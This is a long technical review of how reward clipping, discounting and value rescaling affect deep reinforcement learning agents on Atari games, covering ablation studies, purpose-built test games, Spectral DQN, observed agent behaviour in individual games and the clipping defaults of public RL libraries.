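The effects of clipping and a short planning horizon are hard to separate in Bowling, the game Pohlen and colleagues used to illustrate the harm of clipping. In the full game, Ape-X DQN scored 17.6, less than the 35.2 of random play, while Ape-X DQfD scored 216.3 and beat the expert's 149. Hessel and colleagues found that one of their agents also beat Ape-X DQN in Bowling after they removed discounting, although it did very poorly overall. That agent learned from unclipped rewards too, so clipping, a short planning horizon or both could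 explain Ape-X DQN's low score.

Pohlen and colleagues tested which parts of Ape-X DQfD mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time in six games: Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, H.E.R.O. and Kangaroo.

| Change to the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| No value rescaling | Stable, but much lower scores |
| Pop-Art instead of value rescaling | Learned in some games, but did much worse overall |
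| No penalty for changing the next state's estimate | Faster at first, then performance collapsed |
| No human recordings | Much worse when rewards were rare, but as good or better in games such as Seaquest |

The first two rows show that value rescaling helped this agent learn from full rewards. They don't show whether full rewards were better than clipped ones, because Pohlen and colleagues don't describe a version with clipping. The third row shows that value rescaling wasn't enough to keep learning stable at such a high discount factor.

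The runs with Pop-Art also lasted only 40 hours. Pohlen and colleagues suggest that Pop-Art worked poorly with their agent because the human recordings contain large rewards from the start of training. Updates made before Pop-Art's statistics have adapted could damage the network. An agent that starts without recordings usually encounters large rewards more gradually, so the result may not apply to it.

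### R2D2 and a smaller direct test

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019) reports that R2D2, which learned without human recordings, was the first agent to exceed human level in 52 of the 57 games and quadrupled the previous best result on the benchmark. R2D2 shows that an agent can learn from unclipped rewards in nearly all of these games with the same settings.

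But R2D2 differs from Ape-X DQN in more than its rewards. *Acme* (2020), a paper on a software framework for building such agents, explains that R2D2 adds a network with a memory, learns from whole sequences of play, and uses value rescaling in place of clipping. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) lists a discount factor of 0.997 for R2D2, which gives distant rewards more weight than the usual 0.99 does. Any of these changes could have raised R2D2's scores.

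The same list gives ε = 0.001 for the compression function h, a tenth of the value in Ape-X DQfD. The smaller ε compresses large values more strongly, so an action worth 10,000 points has a compressed value of about 109 instead of 199. The two agents therefore use somewhat different versions of value rescaling.

*Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de la Cruz, Du and Taylor, 2019) compares clipping and value rescaling directly in a smaller experiment. It uses A3C, an actor-critic algorithm in which 16 copies of the agent update a shared network at different times. One version learned from clipped rewards and another from full rewards with value rescaling. The paper also tests both versions with self-imitation, which is extra training on the agent's own past successes.

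The agent with value rescaling and self-imitation did best, with a large improvement in Ms. Pac-Man. De la Cruz and colleagues conclude that distinguishing large rewards from small ones is important in that game. The design is better suited to the question than a comparison of whole agents, because it varies the treatment of rewards and self-imitation separately. But it covers only Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, with three runs of each version. Ms. Pac-Man has rewards of very different sizes, so one would expect clipping to do harm there, and the result can't be extended to the other 55 games.

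### PPO with clipped and full rewards

Sullivan and colleagues trained PPO agents on all 57 games with clipped and with full rewards, three times each. Their main aim was to find out whether five techniques from DreamerV3 would help PPO cope with different reward scales. Besides symlog and the critic with 255 categories, they tested three others:

- A penalty keeps the critic's outputs close to those of a running average of its past versions.
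- The algorithm divides advantages, the differences between the actual and the predicted return, by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns.
- The agent chooses 1% of its actions at random.

With clipped rewards, PPO did about as well with the five techniques as without them. With unclipped rewards, plain PPO did much worse, and adding all five techniques recovered most of the loss. Even then, the agent scored slightly lower than plain PPO with clipping. Sullivan and colleagues call clipping "a simple and strong baseline that is hard to beat".

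They also tested the techniques separately. With unclipped rewards, symlog alone improved performance dramatically, and it was the only technique whose removal from the complete set lowered the Atari scores. Dividing by the percentile gap, a linear method like Pop-Art, helped only slightly. One likely reason is that PPO already normalises advantages within each batch, so a game with large scores doesn't produce larger changes to the policy. That normalisation doesn't change the values the critic has to learn, whereas symlog shrinks them.

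The comparison may still favour clipping, because Sullivan and colleagues kept the default settings of an existing PPO program, and Atari programs of this kind normally clip rewards. They searched for better settings for the agent with all five techniques but found none. They report most results as graphs, so the exact size of clipping's advantage is unclear.

A further problem without symlog was that no single range for the critic's categories could suit every game, since maximum scores run from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. The researchers spread the categories from −15,000 to 15,000 for full rewards, about 118 points apart, and from −1,000 to 1,000 for clipped rewards, about 8 points apart. Sullivan and colleagues found that the choice of range strongly affected performance, so the poor results for categories with full rewards may reflect that choice as much as the rewards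 themselves.

### Why the score alone can't identify the goal

An agent's game score depends on both what it pursues and how well it has learned to pursue it. In Centipede, the clipped agent scored about a ninth as much as the Pop-Art agent, so its policy was far from the best available. But the scores alone don't show whether the agent passed up large rewards in favour of small ones or never learned to play well, whether measured by clipped or unclipped reward.

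Agents with equal scores can also have different goals. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent that eats 64 pellets worth 25 points each and an agent that eats one 1,600-point ghost both score 1,600 points, so they would rank equally in a score table. After clipping, however, the first agent receives a total reward of 64 and the second receives 1.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by evaluating every agent on both the full game score and the sum of the clipped rewards. Suppose a clipped agent earns 6,000 points from 300 rewards, and an agent trained on full rewards earns 9,000 points from 200. Each agent is better at its own goal, as one would expect if clipping had redirected the first agent. If the clipped agent instead earned 6,000 points from 150 rewards, it would be worse at both goals, and poor learning would be the more plausible explanation.

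*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that an agent trained on clipped rewards may behave sensibly by that measure and still fall well short by the full reward. The 57-game table that van Hasselt and colleagues published can't establish this for any particular agent, because it contains only game scores. Those scores can show that an agent did badly by the full reward, but not that it did well by the clipped one.

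## Purpose-built games: when large rewards stop an agent learning from small ones

An agent trained without clipping can tell a large reward from a small one, but the large rewards may make it hard to learn from the small ones. This problem is hard to identify in ordinary Atari games because a low score has many possible causes. Dann and Thangarajah therefore built two games in which large rewards come only after small ones.

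They call this property reward progressivity, meaning that rewards tend to get larger as the task goes on. They expected it to hinder agents that learn action values, particularly when an agent has to succeed in a part of the task with small rewards before it can reach a part with larger ones.

### Ponglantis and Exponential Pong

Ponglantis joins two Atari games. The agent plays Pong until it has scored 10 points, then moves on to Atlantis, a shooting game with rewards about 1,000 times as large. The Pong points hardly affect the final score, but the agent must win them in every episode to reach Atlantis.

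Exponential Pong is Pong with each reward multiplied by 2 to the power of the player's score. If the multiplier uses the score before the point, the first point is worth 1, the eleventh 1,024 and the twenty-first, which wins the match, 1,048,576. The penalty for losing a point grows too. An agent that wins the first ten points has earned 1,023, and losing the next one subtracts 1,024.

Clipping would turn every reward in Exponential Pong back into +1 or −1, the same rewards as ordinary Pong, which DQN plays well. A 21–0 win earns the most with or without clipping, so a clipped agent that learned to win every point would also get the highest possible score in Exponential Pong.

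Dann and Thangarajah found that standard agents of the kind that learn action values struggled badly on both games.

### How large rewards drown out small ones

Pop-Art divides all of a game's learning targets by a single number, their spread. Suppose the spread is 1 while the agent has played only the Pong phase of Ponglantis, so that winning a point raises a normalised target by 1. Once the agent reaches Atlantis, the spread might rise to 1,000, and the same point would raise the target by only 0.001. An error of 0.01 in the network's output, which was harmless before, would now amount to 10 points, as much as the whole Pong phase is worth. The network's outputs would no longer reliably show which paddle movement wins the point.

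The best policy is still the same, but the network learns most from the largest errors, and these now come from Atlantis.

Discounting weakens the incentive that the prospect of Atlantis gives the agent to play Pong well. If each Pong point takes 60 decisions, or about four seconds of play, and the discount factor is 0.99, a 1,000-point reward at the start of Atlantis is worth only about 2.4 points at the start of Pong, 600 decisions earlier. With one Pong point left to play, it is worth about 550. The incentive is therefore weakest at the start of Pong, where every episode begins.

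Value rescaling should help more because it compresses large values more than small ones. The table compares a large reward with a small one when the agent expects no other reward. The value-rescaling figures use the compression function h with ε = 0.01.

| Rewards compared | Full rewards or Pop-Art | Value rescaling | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis reward of 1,000 and Pong point | 1,000 to 1 | 96 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
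| Last and first points in Exponential Pong | 1,048,576 to 1 | about 27,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Value rescaling reduces the imbalance in Ponglantis about tenfold, but the imbalance that remains in Exponential Pong is far larger than the original one in Ponglantis. Return-based scaling, the method of Schaul and colleagues, divides errors by one number per game, so it would leave the ratios in the second column unchanged, as Pop-Art does.

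When the small and large rewards come from separate games, a designer can give each game its own scale. *ARROW* (2026), a study of agents that learn several tasks, reports that during development, agents did poorly at Atari games with small rewards until each game had a fixed scale, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. An automatic, non-linear alternative made agents worse at single games. In Ponglantis, using separate scales for Pong and Atlantis would change the relative value of the two kinds of reward within the same game, which removing clipping was meant to avoid.

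The agent's own play can make the imbalance worse. If it gets worse at Pong, it reaches Atlantis less often and collects less experience there. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyse how what an agent has learned affects the data it gets next. They found that this dependence can trap an agent on a series of plateaus, where it learns one thing at a time even though learning several at once would be faster. Their analysis is about learning in general and doesn't require rewards of different sizes.

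### Other possible causes of the failures

Pong and Atlantis also look different and require different skills. Learning Atlantis could therefore make the network worse at Pong even if every reward were worth 1. Researchers call this catastrophic interference, and Ponglantis alone can't separate it from the effect of reward size.

Exponential Pong is more informative on this point because the agent plays the same game throughout. Interference is rare in ordinary Pong. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) divided games into stages by score and trained an agent on one stage at a time. In Pong, training on one stage generally also improved the agent's predictions at other scores.

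But Exponential Pong is also hard because winning a few points can lower an agent's score. Each point the agent wins doubles the penalty for points it loses later. An agent that loses every point scores −21. An agent that wins the first five points and then loses 21 in a row earns 31 points and loses 21 × 32 = 672, for a total of −641, even though it played better. Until an agent wins at least half of its points, it may do better by not scoring at all. This could explain part of the failure on this game, and it would be a problem even if the network learned every value perfectly. With clipped rewards, the two agents score −21 and −16, so the better player gets the higher score.

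### Spectral DQN: splitting each reward into parts

Dann and Thangarajah proposed Spectral DQN, an agent that divides each reward into parts they call frequencies, none larger than 1. The lowest part fills first, and higher parts become active only when a reward is large enough to reach them. Each part is weighted by a power of a base b, and the weighted parts add up to the original reward.

In base 2, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 is divided as follows:

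| Range of the reward | Weight | Size of the part | Weight × part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 to 7 | 4 | 0.875 | 3.5 |
| 7 to 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The third part is 0.875 because 6.5 is seven eighths of the way from 3 to 7. The last column adds up to 6.5, so the split preserves the total.

For rewards in whole points, the lowest part is the clipped reward, which is 1 for both a point in Pong and a hit in Atlantis. Spectral DQN keeps this signal, which a clipped agent learns from, and adds further parts to record how large each reward was. A reward of 1,000 fills nine parts and most of a tenth.

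The network learns a separate action value for each part. To choose an action, the agent multiplies these values by their weights and adds them:

Q = Q₀ + bQ₁ + b²Q₂ + …

During training, the errors in the different parts are similar in size, so the algorithm can weight small and large rewards more evenly. When the agent reaches Atlantis, a point in Pong is still worth 1 in the lowest part instead of shrinking to 0.001.

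The weighted sum also gives the correct value when outcomes are random. In the earlier example, the agent chose between a sure 100 points and an even chance of 250 or nothing. A reward of 250 fills the seven lowest parts, which are worth 127 points together, and 96% of the eighth, which adds the other 123. Because the agent gets the 250 only half the time, the average of each part is half as large, and the weighted sum is 63.5 + 61.5 = 125 points. The agent correctly prefers the gamble, whereas value rescaling led it to take the sure 100.

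Dann and Thangarajah report that Spectral DQN got much further than the standard methods on both test games. This supports their explanation, because the split changes how strongly the network learns from each reward while leaving the full game score as the goal. It also suggests that if the trap in Exponential Pong held the other agents back, it was possible to escape. However, Spectral DQN learns many more outputs than an ordinary DQN, and extra outputs can help a network in other ways. These results are therefore stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for any one explanation of why it works.

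### Small errors with large weights

*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) later placed this kind of split in a more general family of algorithms. These algorithms let a designer divide the reward into any number of channels whose weighted sum equals the original reward, and compress the value of each channel with a different function.

One of their examples closely resembles Spectral DQN. It splits each reward between 0 and 100 across three channels, which cover 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 10 to 100 and are each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A reward of 50 fills the first two channels and four ninths of the third. Multiplying each channel's value by the width of its range (1, 9 or 90) and adding the results gives 1 + 9 + 40 = 50.

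The second example puts each reward into a single channel according to its size. A reward of 50 adds 0.5 to the highest of the three channels and nothing to the other two. Each channel therefore receives fewer rewards, which can slow learning. Spectral DQN instead fills the channels from the lowest up, so the lowest channel receives a signal from every reward.

All the channels have to learn their values using the same next action, the one with the highest combined value. Fatemi and Tavakoli cite earlier work by Russell and Zimdars showing that an agent can learn a poor policy if each channel is trained as though it alone determined the next action. Suppose one channel's value is based on Ms. Pac-Man turning left for a pellet and another's on her turning right for a ghost. The sum of the two values would include both rewards, although she can only go one way.

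Fatemi and Tavakoli also warn that the large weights magnify errors. In base 2, the eleventh part has a weight of 1,024, so an error of 0.001 in that part changes the total by about one point. In the Pong phase of Ponglantis, that is as much as the agent can win in a rally. Spectral DQN preserves the effect of small rewards during training, but errors can still outweigh them when the agent chooses an action, unless its estimates for the highest parts are very accurate or nearly the same for every action.

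### From constructed games to ordinary ones

Ponglantis and Exponential Pong show that an agent can fail because its rewards grow, and they make the likely cause easy to see. They can't show how often this happens elsewhere, because Dann and Thangarajah chose extreme reward sizes. They made the last point of a match worth a million times the first, which few designers would do.

Spectral DQN was also tested on six standard Atari games that didn't obviously favour it. It comfortably beat the comparison methods in three of the games and did worse than one of those methods in one game. These results show that Spectral DQN can be useful outside the games its designers built for it. But six games are too few to show how often large rewards stop an agent learning from small ones, and the wins could come from some other advantage of the method.

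In a larger experiment, Fedus and colleagues found that interference between stages of the same game is common. When an agent stopped improving, they started a copy from the position where the original had reached its highest score. The copy trained only on what came next, so it couldn't damage the original's play in the earlier stages. In Montezuma's Revenge, the original was stuck at about 6,600 points, while the copy reached up to 14,500.

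Fedus and colleagues repeated this across the Atari games with Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN. The copy beat the original in 75% of the games, with a median improvement of 25%. Training the original for twice as long gave a median improvement of 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network gave 7.4%. Many agents therefore struggle to learn a later stage without harming an earlier one. The experiments didn't vary the size of the rewards, so the results don't show how many of these cases involve progressive rewards.

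Progressive rewards do occur in games that people play for fun. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 board and merges equal ones. *Mastering 2048 with Delayed Temporal Coherence Learning* (2016) explains that each merge earns the value of the new tile. Building a 2,048 tile entirely from 2s takes 1,023 merges, of which 512 earn 4 points each, 256 earn 8, and so on up to a single merge that earns 2,048.

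The problem in Ponglantis would be milder in 2048 for an agent trained on full rewards, because it can't make high-scoring merges without making hundreds of low-scoring ones. Clipping would hardly change the agent's goal. The game starts with two tiles, every move adds one, every merge removes one, and the game ends with all 16 squares full, so the total number of merges is always 14 less than the number of moves. If each merge counts as one reward, the clipped agent would therefore try to survive for as long as possible. On such a small board, it can only do that by building larger and larger tiles, which is also how a player gets a high score.

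## Observed play: what agents did in individual games

A description of how an agent played can sometimes show what it was pursuing, which its score alone can't. Van Hasselt and colleagues described how their clipped and Pop-Art agents played Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot. Most other games have descriptions of clipped agents only, or none at all. The table gives the two agents' scores in seven games with rewards of different sizes.

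| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Full rewards with Pop-Art | Descriptions of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 | Both agents |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 | Both agents |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 68.1 | 102.1 | Other clipped agents |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −9,022 | −13,585 | Neither agent |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 418.5 | 344.1 | Other clipped agents |
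| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 16,453 | 10,932 | Other clipped agents |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | −29.9 | −2.6 | Other agents, briefly |

### Ms. Pac-Man

After eating a power pellet, Ms. Pac-Man can eat ghosts for a short time. The first ghost is worth 200 points, and each further one is worth twice as much as the last. All four together are worth 3,000 points, as much as 300 ordinary pellets at 10 points each, but after clipping they are worth only as much as four pellets.

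In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues wrote that a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man was worth 25 points and a ghost 100 or more, but van Hasselt and Hessel's 2018 article gave 10 points for a pellet and 200 to 1,600 for a ghost. The later values are probably right, because they match those in two papers from other researchers, *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies* (2017) and *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020). The later values also show a larger difference between pellets and ghosts, which clipping hides.

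The two accounts also differ on the clipped agent's behaviour. In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues wrote that it valued ghosts no more than pellets, so it might still have eaten a ghost that came close. In 2018, van Hasselt and Hessel made the stronger claim that clipped agents eat only pellets and never chase ghosts. In both accounts, the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts.

The Pop-Art agent scored about 2,250 points more per game. A full set of four ghosts is worth more than that, so a few extra ghosts per game could explain the whole difference. Neither publication reports how many ghosts each agent ate.

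An agent can eat mostly pellets even when its rewards aren't clipped. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a Pac-Man agent that earned 1 for a pellet, 5 for a power pellet, and 20, 40, 80 and 160 for successive ghosts. These rewards have the same proportions as the points in Ms. Pac-Man, but the agent still concentrated on ordinary pellets because the maze contained so many. The evidence that clipping had an effect is therefore the difference between van Hasselt and colleagues' two agents, since the clipped agent's behaviour alone would prove little.

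In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Baram and Mannor recorded 120,000 game states from a DQN agent trained with clipped rewards, along with the network's activity and value estimates, and mapped which states the network represented similarly. In their Pac-Man game, ordinary pellets were worth 1 point, the four bonus pellets were worth 5 each, and a box that occasionally appeared was worth 100. The agent gave relatively low values to states in which the box was visible, and Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to clipping.

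Clipping made the box worth no more than a pellet, which explains why the box didn't raise the agent's value estimates by much. But even a reward of 1 should raise them slightly, so the low estimates probably have another cause too. For example, fewer pellets may be left when the box appears.

The same agent went for the four bonus pellets in a fixed order, although clipping made them worth no more than ordinary pellets. Bonus pellets make the ghosts harmless for a while, which helps the agent survive and collect more rewards. An agent trained with clipped rewards can therefore learn to seek out a high-scoring object because it helps the agent collect later rewards.

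### Time Pilot

In Time Pilot, a shooting game, the player can advance to the next level by destroying a mothership. The Pop-Art agent learned to do this quickly and earned many points. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but it scored 8,339 points to the Pop-Art agent's 4,870.

Van Hasselt and colleagues say the clipped agent's safer, more uniform strategy earns more points in the long run. They suggest that the Pop-Art agent didn't learn that strategy because it was short-sighted. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so, they write, the agents optimised only rewards within "a dozen or so seconds". A reward 12 seconds, or 180 decisions, away counts for about 16% of its value. The Pop-Art agent could therefore learn the benefit of destroying the mothership but gave little weight to what happened later in the next level.

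A NeurIPS 2016 reviewer objected that 0.99 is a high discount factor and doesn't seem short-sighted. It is high for a task of 100 decisions, but an evaluation game could last 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions. Another reviewer wanted to see the method with a tuned discount factor, which would have tested the explanation directly. If a longer horizon led the Pop-Art agent to leave the mothership alone and score more, short-sightedness would be the likely cause.

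Poor learning could also have contributed. The Pop-Art agent scored only about 1,300 points more than random play, so it may have reached the next level without learning to play it well.

### Videos without counts

The descriptions of Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot come from the researchers who developed Pop-Art. Van Hasselt and colleagues submitted video with their paper. One reviewer found the recordings convincing, especially the one of Centipede. Another couldn't open the supplementary files. The 2018 article links to two videos of Ms. Pac-Man, one for each kind of agent.

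A video can show that an agent sometimes hunts ghosts, but not how often. The researchers also chose which games to describe, and they may have chosen those with the clearest differences. They could have counted the ghosts and motherships over the 100 evaluation episodes per game, but they published only average scores.

### Bowling

A game of Bowling has ten turns with up to two balls each. As in ordinary ten-pin bowling, the player earns a bonus for knocking down all ten pins with the first ball (a strike) or with both balls (a spare). According to *Deep TAMER* (2017), the highest possible score is 270 instead of the usual 300 because the player gets no extra balls after the tenth turn.

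Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, report that an agent trained on clipped rewards learned to avoid strikes and spares. They explain that its best strategy is to knock the pins down one by one, because it prefers many small rewards to a single large one. They don't report how many strikes or spares it made.

As the earlier one-throw example showed, a clipped agent has no reason to prefer ten pins to one, and the timing of rewards in the full game may even give it a reason to avoid strikes. *FRESH* (2020), a paper on training agents with human feedback, explains that when all the pins fall in one turn, the game delays the reward until the end of the next turn and combines it with that turn's reward.

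Suppose the agent bowls a strike and then knocks down seven pins in the next turn. It earns 17 points for the strike and 7 for the second turn, but receives them as a single reward of 24, which clipping reduces to 1. If it had knocked down one pin in each turn, it would have scored only 2 points but received two rewards of 1, so the strike leaves it with one fewer clipped reward. This is an inference from the rules, but it fits the behaviour Toromanoff and colleagues describe.

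In Bowling, a player who makes no strikes or spares can knock down at most nine pins per turn and score at most 90 points. The Pop-Art agent averaged 102.1 in van Hasselt and colleagues' table, so it must have made strikes or spares in at least some games. The clipped agent averaged 68.1, which is possible without any strikes or spares.

However, that clipped agent didn't knock the pins down one by one. Hitting one pin with each ball scores only 20 points, less than the 23.1 of random play. Ape-X DQN, the clipped agent that scored 17.6 in a different experiment, comes much closer to that strategy.

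Toromanoff and colleagues also suspected that clipping made agents worse at Kangaroo. Their agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one. They blamed this mainly on poor exploration, but added that a clipped agent can't detect whether a new level gives larger rewards. In van Hasselt and colleagues' experiment, removing clipping made little difference in Kangaroo: the agent scored 13,150 without it and 12,992 with it.

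### Skiing

In Skiing, the player has to get down a slope quickly while passing through gates. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), the agent receives a small negative reward at every step for elapsed time, and the game adds five seconds to the total time for each missed gate, but only at the finish.

Clipping turns every negative reward into −1, so the final penalty is the same whether the agent misses one gate or all of them. The agent therefore has no reason to pass through the gates and should reach the bottom as fast as it can. The same paper concludes that clipping makes the game impossible to learn. This is an inference from the rules, since nobody has published how many gates an agent trained with clipped rewards passes.

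Yet the clipped agent scored −9,022, much better than the Pop-Art agent's −13,585. The discount factor may explain why. According to the 2021 paper, an agent with a short horizon prefers to take longer because this delays the penalty at the end.

The scores suggest how strong this incentive is. A nearly perfect run takes about 500 decisions, or 33 seconds, and the best agent in the paper scored −3,697, so the score appears to count hundredths of a second. Each decision then costs about 6.7 points, and each missed gate costs 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing forever without finishing costs

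6.7 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 670 points

An agent that has missed two gates receives a penalty of 1,000 points if it finishes now, so it would do better never to finish. With clipping, the penalty is only 1 for finishing and 100 for continuing forever, so the agent does better to finish. Clipping therefore keeps the incentive to finish but removes the incentive to pass through gates.

The best agent in the 2021 paper used a discount factor of about 0.9998 and beat the reference human's score of −4,337. With that discount factor, an agent that continues forever loses about 33,000 points, more than the penalty for missing 60 gates, so finishing is always better. The longer horizon wasn't sufficient, though. An ordinary DQN that differed from the best agent only in the error it minimised scored −29,751, close to the 30,000 hundredths of a second in 4,500 decisions, which the paper gives as the length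 of a very slow run.

Even agents that learn from full rewards find Skiing hard, because they have to connect the final penalty to gates they missed long before. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) reports that Agent57's best run took 43.5 billion steps to reach human level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) replaced the game's own reward during training with one based on direction, speed and changes in score, but still used the original reward for evaluation.

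### Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and bricks in higher rows are worth more points. Clipping gives every brick the same reward. This should hardly change the best strategy, because a player who clears the whole screen earns the most points and the most reward.

In Breakout, the DQN agent with clipped rewards that Zahavy and colleagues studied went for the high bricks. It dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. Above the wall, the ball breaks many bricks in quick succession, so this strategy works well whether the reward is based on bricks broken or points scored. The network's value estimate rose as the tunnel neared completion and peaked when the tunnel was finished.

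The agent may not have planned the tunnel. *ToyBox* (2018) describes a test of whether other Breakout agents understood the value of tunnels. The researchers gave the agents boards where only one brick blocked a tunnel, and varied the tunnel's location. An agent that understood should have aimed for that brick. Instead, the agents sent the ball to the same places regardless of the board. One agent favoured the right side after 10 million training steps, and another favoured the centre column after 50 million. These agents had learned where to hit the ball, which can look like planning on a normal board.

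The Pop-Art agent scored 344.1 in Breakout, less than the clipped agent's 418.5. Without a description of its play, it is unclear whether the lower score reflects a different strategy or less accurate control of the paddle.

### Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player shoots enemies and collects divers. At first, an enemy is worth 20 points and a rescued diver 50, but the player earns the points for divers only by surfacing with six of them. Each rescue of six also raises the value of later enemies by 10 points and of later divers by 50, up to 90 and 1,000. The first six divers are worth the same as 15 enemies. After clipping, they are worth no more than six enemies, and the rising values don't increase the agent's reward.

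Zahavy and colleagues found that their clipped agent killed as many enemies as it could and never collected more than two divers. It had learned not to surface without a diver, which costs a life, and to surface for oxygen when it had one. But its value estimates didn't rise when a diver was nearby or on board. Images of which pixels affected the estimates suggest that the agent sometimes mistook divers for enemies and shot at them, and sometimes didn't notice them.

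Zahavy and colleagues name two causes, clipping and the long wait for the reward, but they couldn't separate them because they had no unclipped agent for comparison. The wait alone could explain the behavior. If collecting six divers takes 30 seconds, or 450 decisions, a reward of 300 points is worth only about 3 points at the start with a discount factor of 0.99. Even an agent trained on full rewards would then do better to shoot the next enemy for 20 points.

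The scores fit this explanation, because the Pop-Art agent, which learned from full rewards, scored 10,932 to the clipped agent's 16,453. But van Hasselt and colleagues don't report how many divers either agent rescued.

### Pitfall!

In Pitfall!, the player searches a jungle for treasures worth 2,000 to 5,000 points, and some accidents deduct as little as 1 point. After clipping, a one-point loss cancels out a whole treasure. A route with two such losses and a 2,000-point treasure earns 1,998 points, but its clipped rewards add up to −1, so an agent trained on them should stay where it is.

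*Go-Explore* (2019) therefore made an exception for this game and multiplied rewards by 0.001 instead of clipping them. A treasure then gives a reward of 2 to 5, and a one-point loss gives −0.001. This keeps the rewards small without changing the best policy.

For most agents, the distortion never matters because they don't find any treasure. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that random exploration in Pitfall! leads to far more losses than gains, so agents learn to do nothing. Doing nothing is a good way to avoid losses with or without clipping, which fits both agents' scores of slightly below zero. Pohlen and colleagues' Ape-X DQfD scored 3,997 points, but it learned from expert recordings, so it didn't have to discover the treasures by chance.

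## Current practice: how today's game-playing agents treat reward size

Many Atari agents still learn from clipped rewards, more than a decade after DQN. By default, several popular software libraries clip rewards and others pass on the full rewards, so the same learning algorithm can optimize for different goals depending on the library.

### Defaults in public code

Programmers usually put wrappers between an agent and the Atari emulator. These small programs shrink the screen, repeat each action for several frames and often clip the reward. *Atari Wrappers*, part of the documentation for the Stable-Baselines3 library of learning algorithms, lists clipping as on by default. CleanRL's *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)* describes an Atari program that also uses a clipping wrapper.

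These defaults carry over into finished agents. Hugging Face, a site where people share trained models, hosts a Seaquest agent that was trained for 10 million steps with Stable-Baselines3's standard wrapper. The agent's settings leave clipping on, so it learned from clipped rewards.

RLlib, another library, clips rewards by default only in Atari games, according to a reply to Shah's question *atari score vs reward in rllib dqn implementation*. RLlib still displays the average unclipped score, so a user may not notice that the agent is learning from clipped rewards. The person who replied also ran a quick test on Breakout and found that clipping made little difference, at least early on. That result would be expected in a game where clearing the screen is best with or without clipping, but a single short test is weak evidence.

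Sources disagree on whether Gymnasium, a library maintained by the Farama Foundation, clips rewards by default. Castro lists clipping as on by default in Gymnasium, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and Dopamine, a research framework he helped write. But the wrapper in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* has no clipping option. Castro may have used a different version or counted a separate clipping wrapper that Gymnasium also provides.

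Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, which describes a newer tool for running many games in parallel, is consistent with the code. This tool clips rewards by default, and programmers have to turn clipping off to match Gymnasium's wrapper. EnvPool's *Atari* documents another parallel tool, which does not clip rewards by default.

A programmer who moves an agent from Stable-Baselines3's wrapper to EnvPool can remove reward clipping without changing the learning algorithm. The agent would then learn from the full game score, but it might play much worse, as plain PPO did with full rewards in Sullivan and colleagues' experiments.

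### Published agents

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used IMPALA's original Atari settings, which include clipping rewards to between −1 and 1. R2D2 and Agent57 instead learn from unclipped rewards and compress their value estimates.

Reward clipping is still normal in new research. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the agent learns from rewards clipped to −1, 0 and +1, but the reported results use the full game score, as with DQN in 2013. The paper discloses one departure from the standard Atari procedure, a longer frame skip, so it treats clipping as part of the standard.

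Some software uses clipping and value rescaling together. LightZero, an open-source toolkit for agents similar to MuZero, compressed values with Pohlen and colleagues' function h, but its Atari settings also clipped the rewards. In *Clipping reward in Atari while using invertible transform for reward and value*, marintoro (2024) asked about this combination and pointed out that h was meant to make clipping unnecessary.

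With clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, the rescaling function h only reduces the largest possible return from 100 to about 10. It can still make the agent too cautious when outcomes are random.

| Agent or library | Year of source | Reward the agent learns from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 | Undated | Clipped by default | Stable-Baselines3 |
| CleanRL's PPO for Atari | Undated | Clipped | CleanRL |
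| Dopamine | 2025 | Clipped by default | Castro |
| RLlib | Undated | Clipped by default on Atari | Shah |
| Parallel version of the Arcade Learning Environment | Undated | Clipped by default | Farama Foundation |
| Gymnasium's Atari wrapper | Undated | Full | Farama Foundation |
| EnvPool | Undated | Full by default | EnvPool |
| IMPALA on Atari | 2018 | Clipped | *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
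| LightZero on Atari | 2024 | Clipped, with compressed values | marintoro |
| Agent in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* | 2026 | Clipped | *Optimistic Policy Regularization* |

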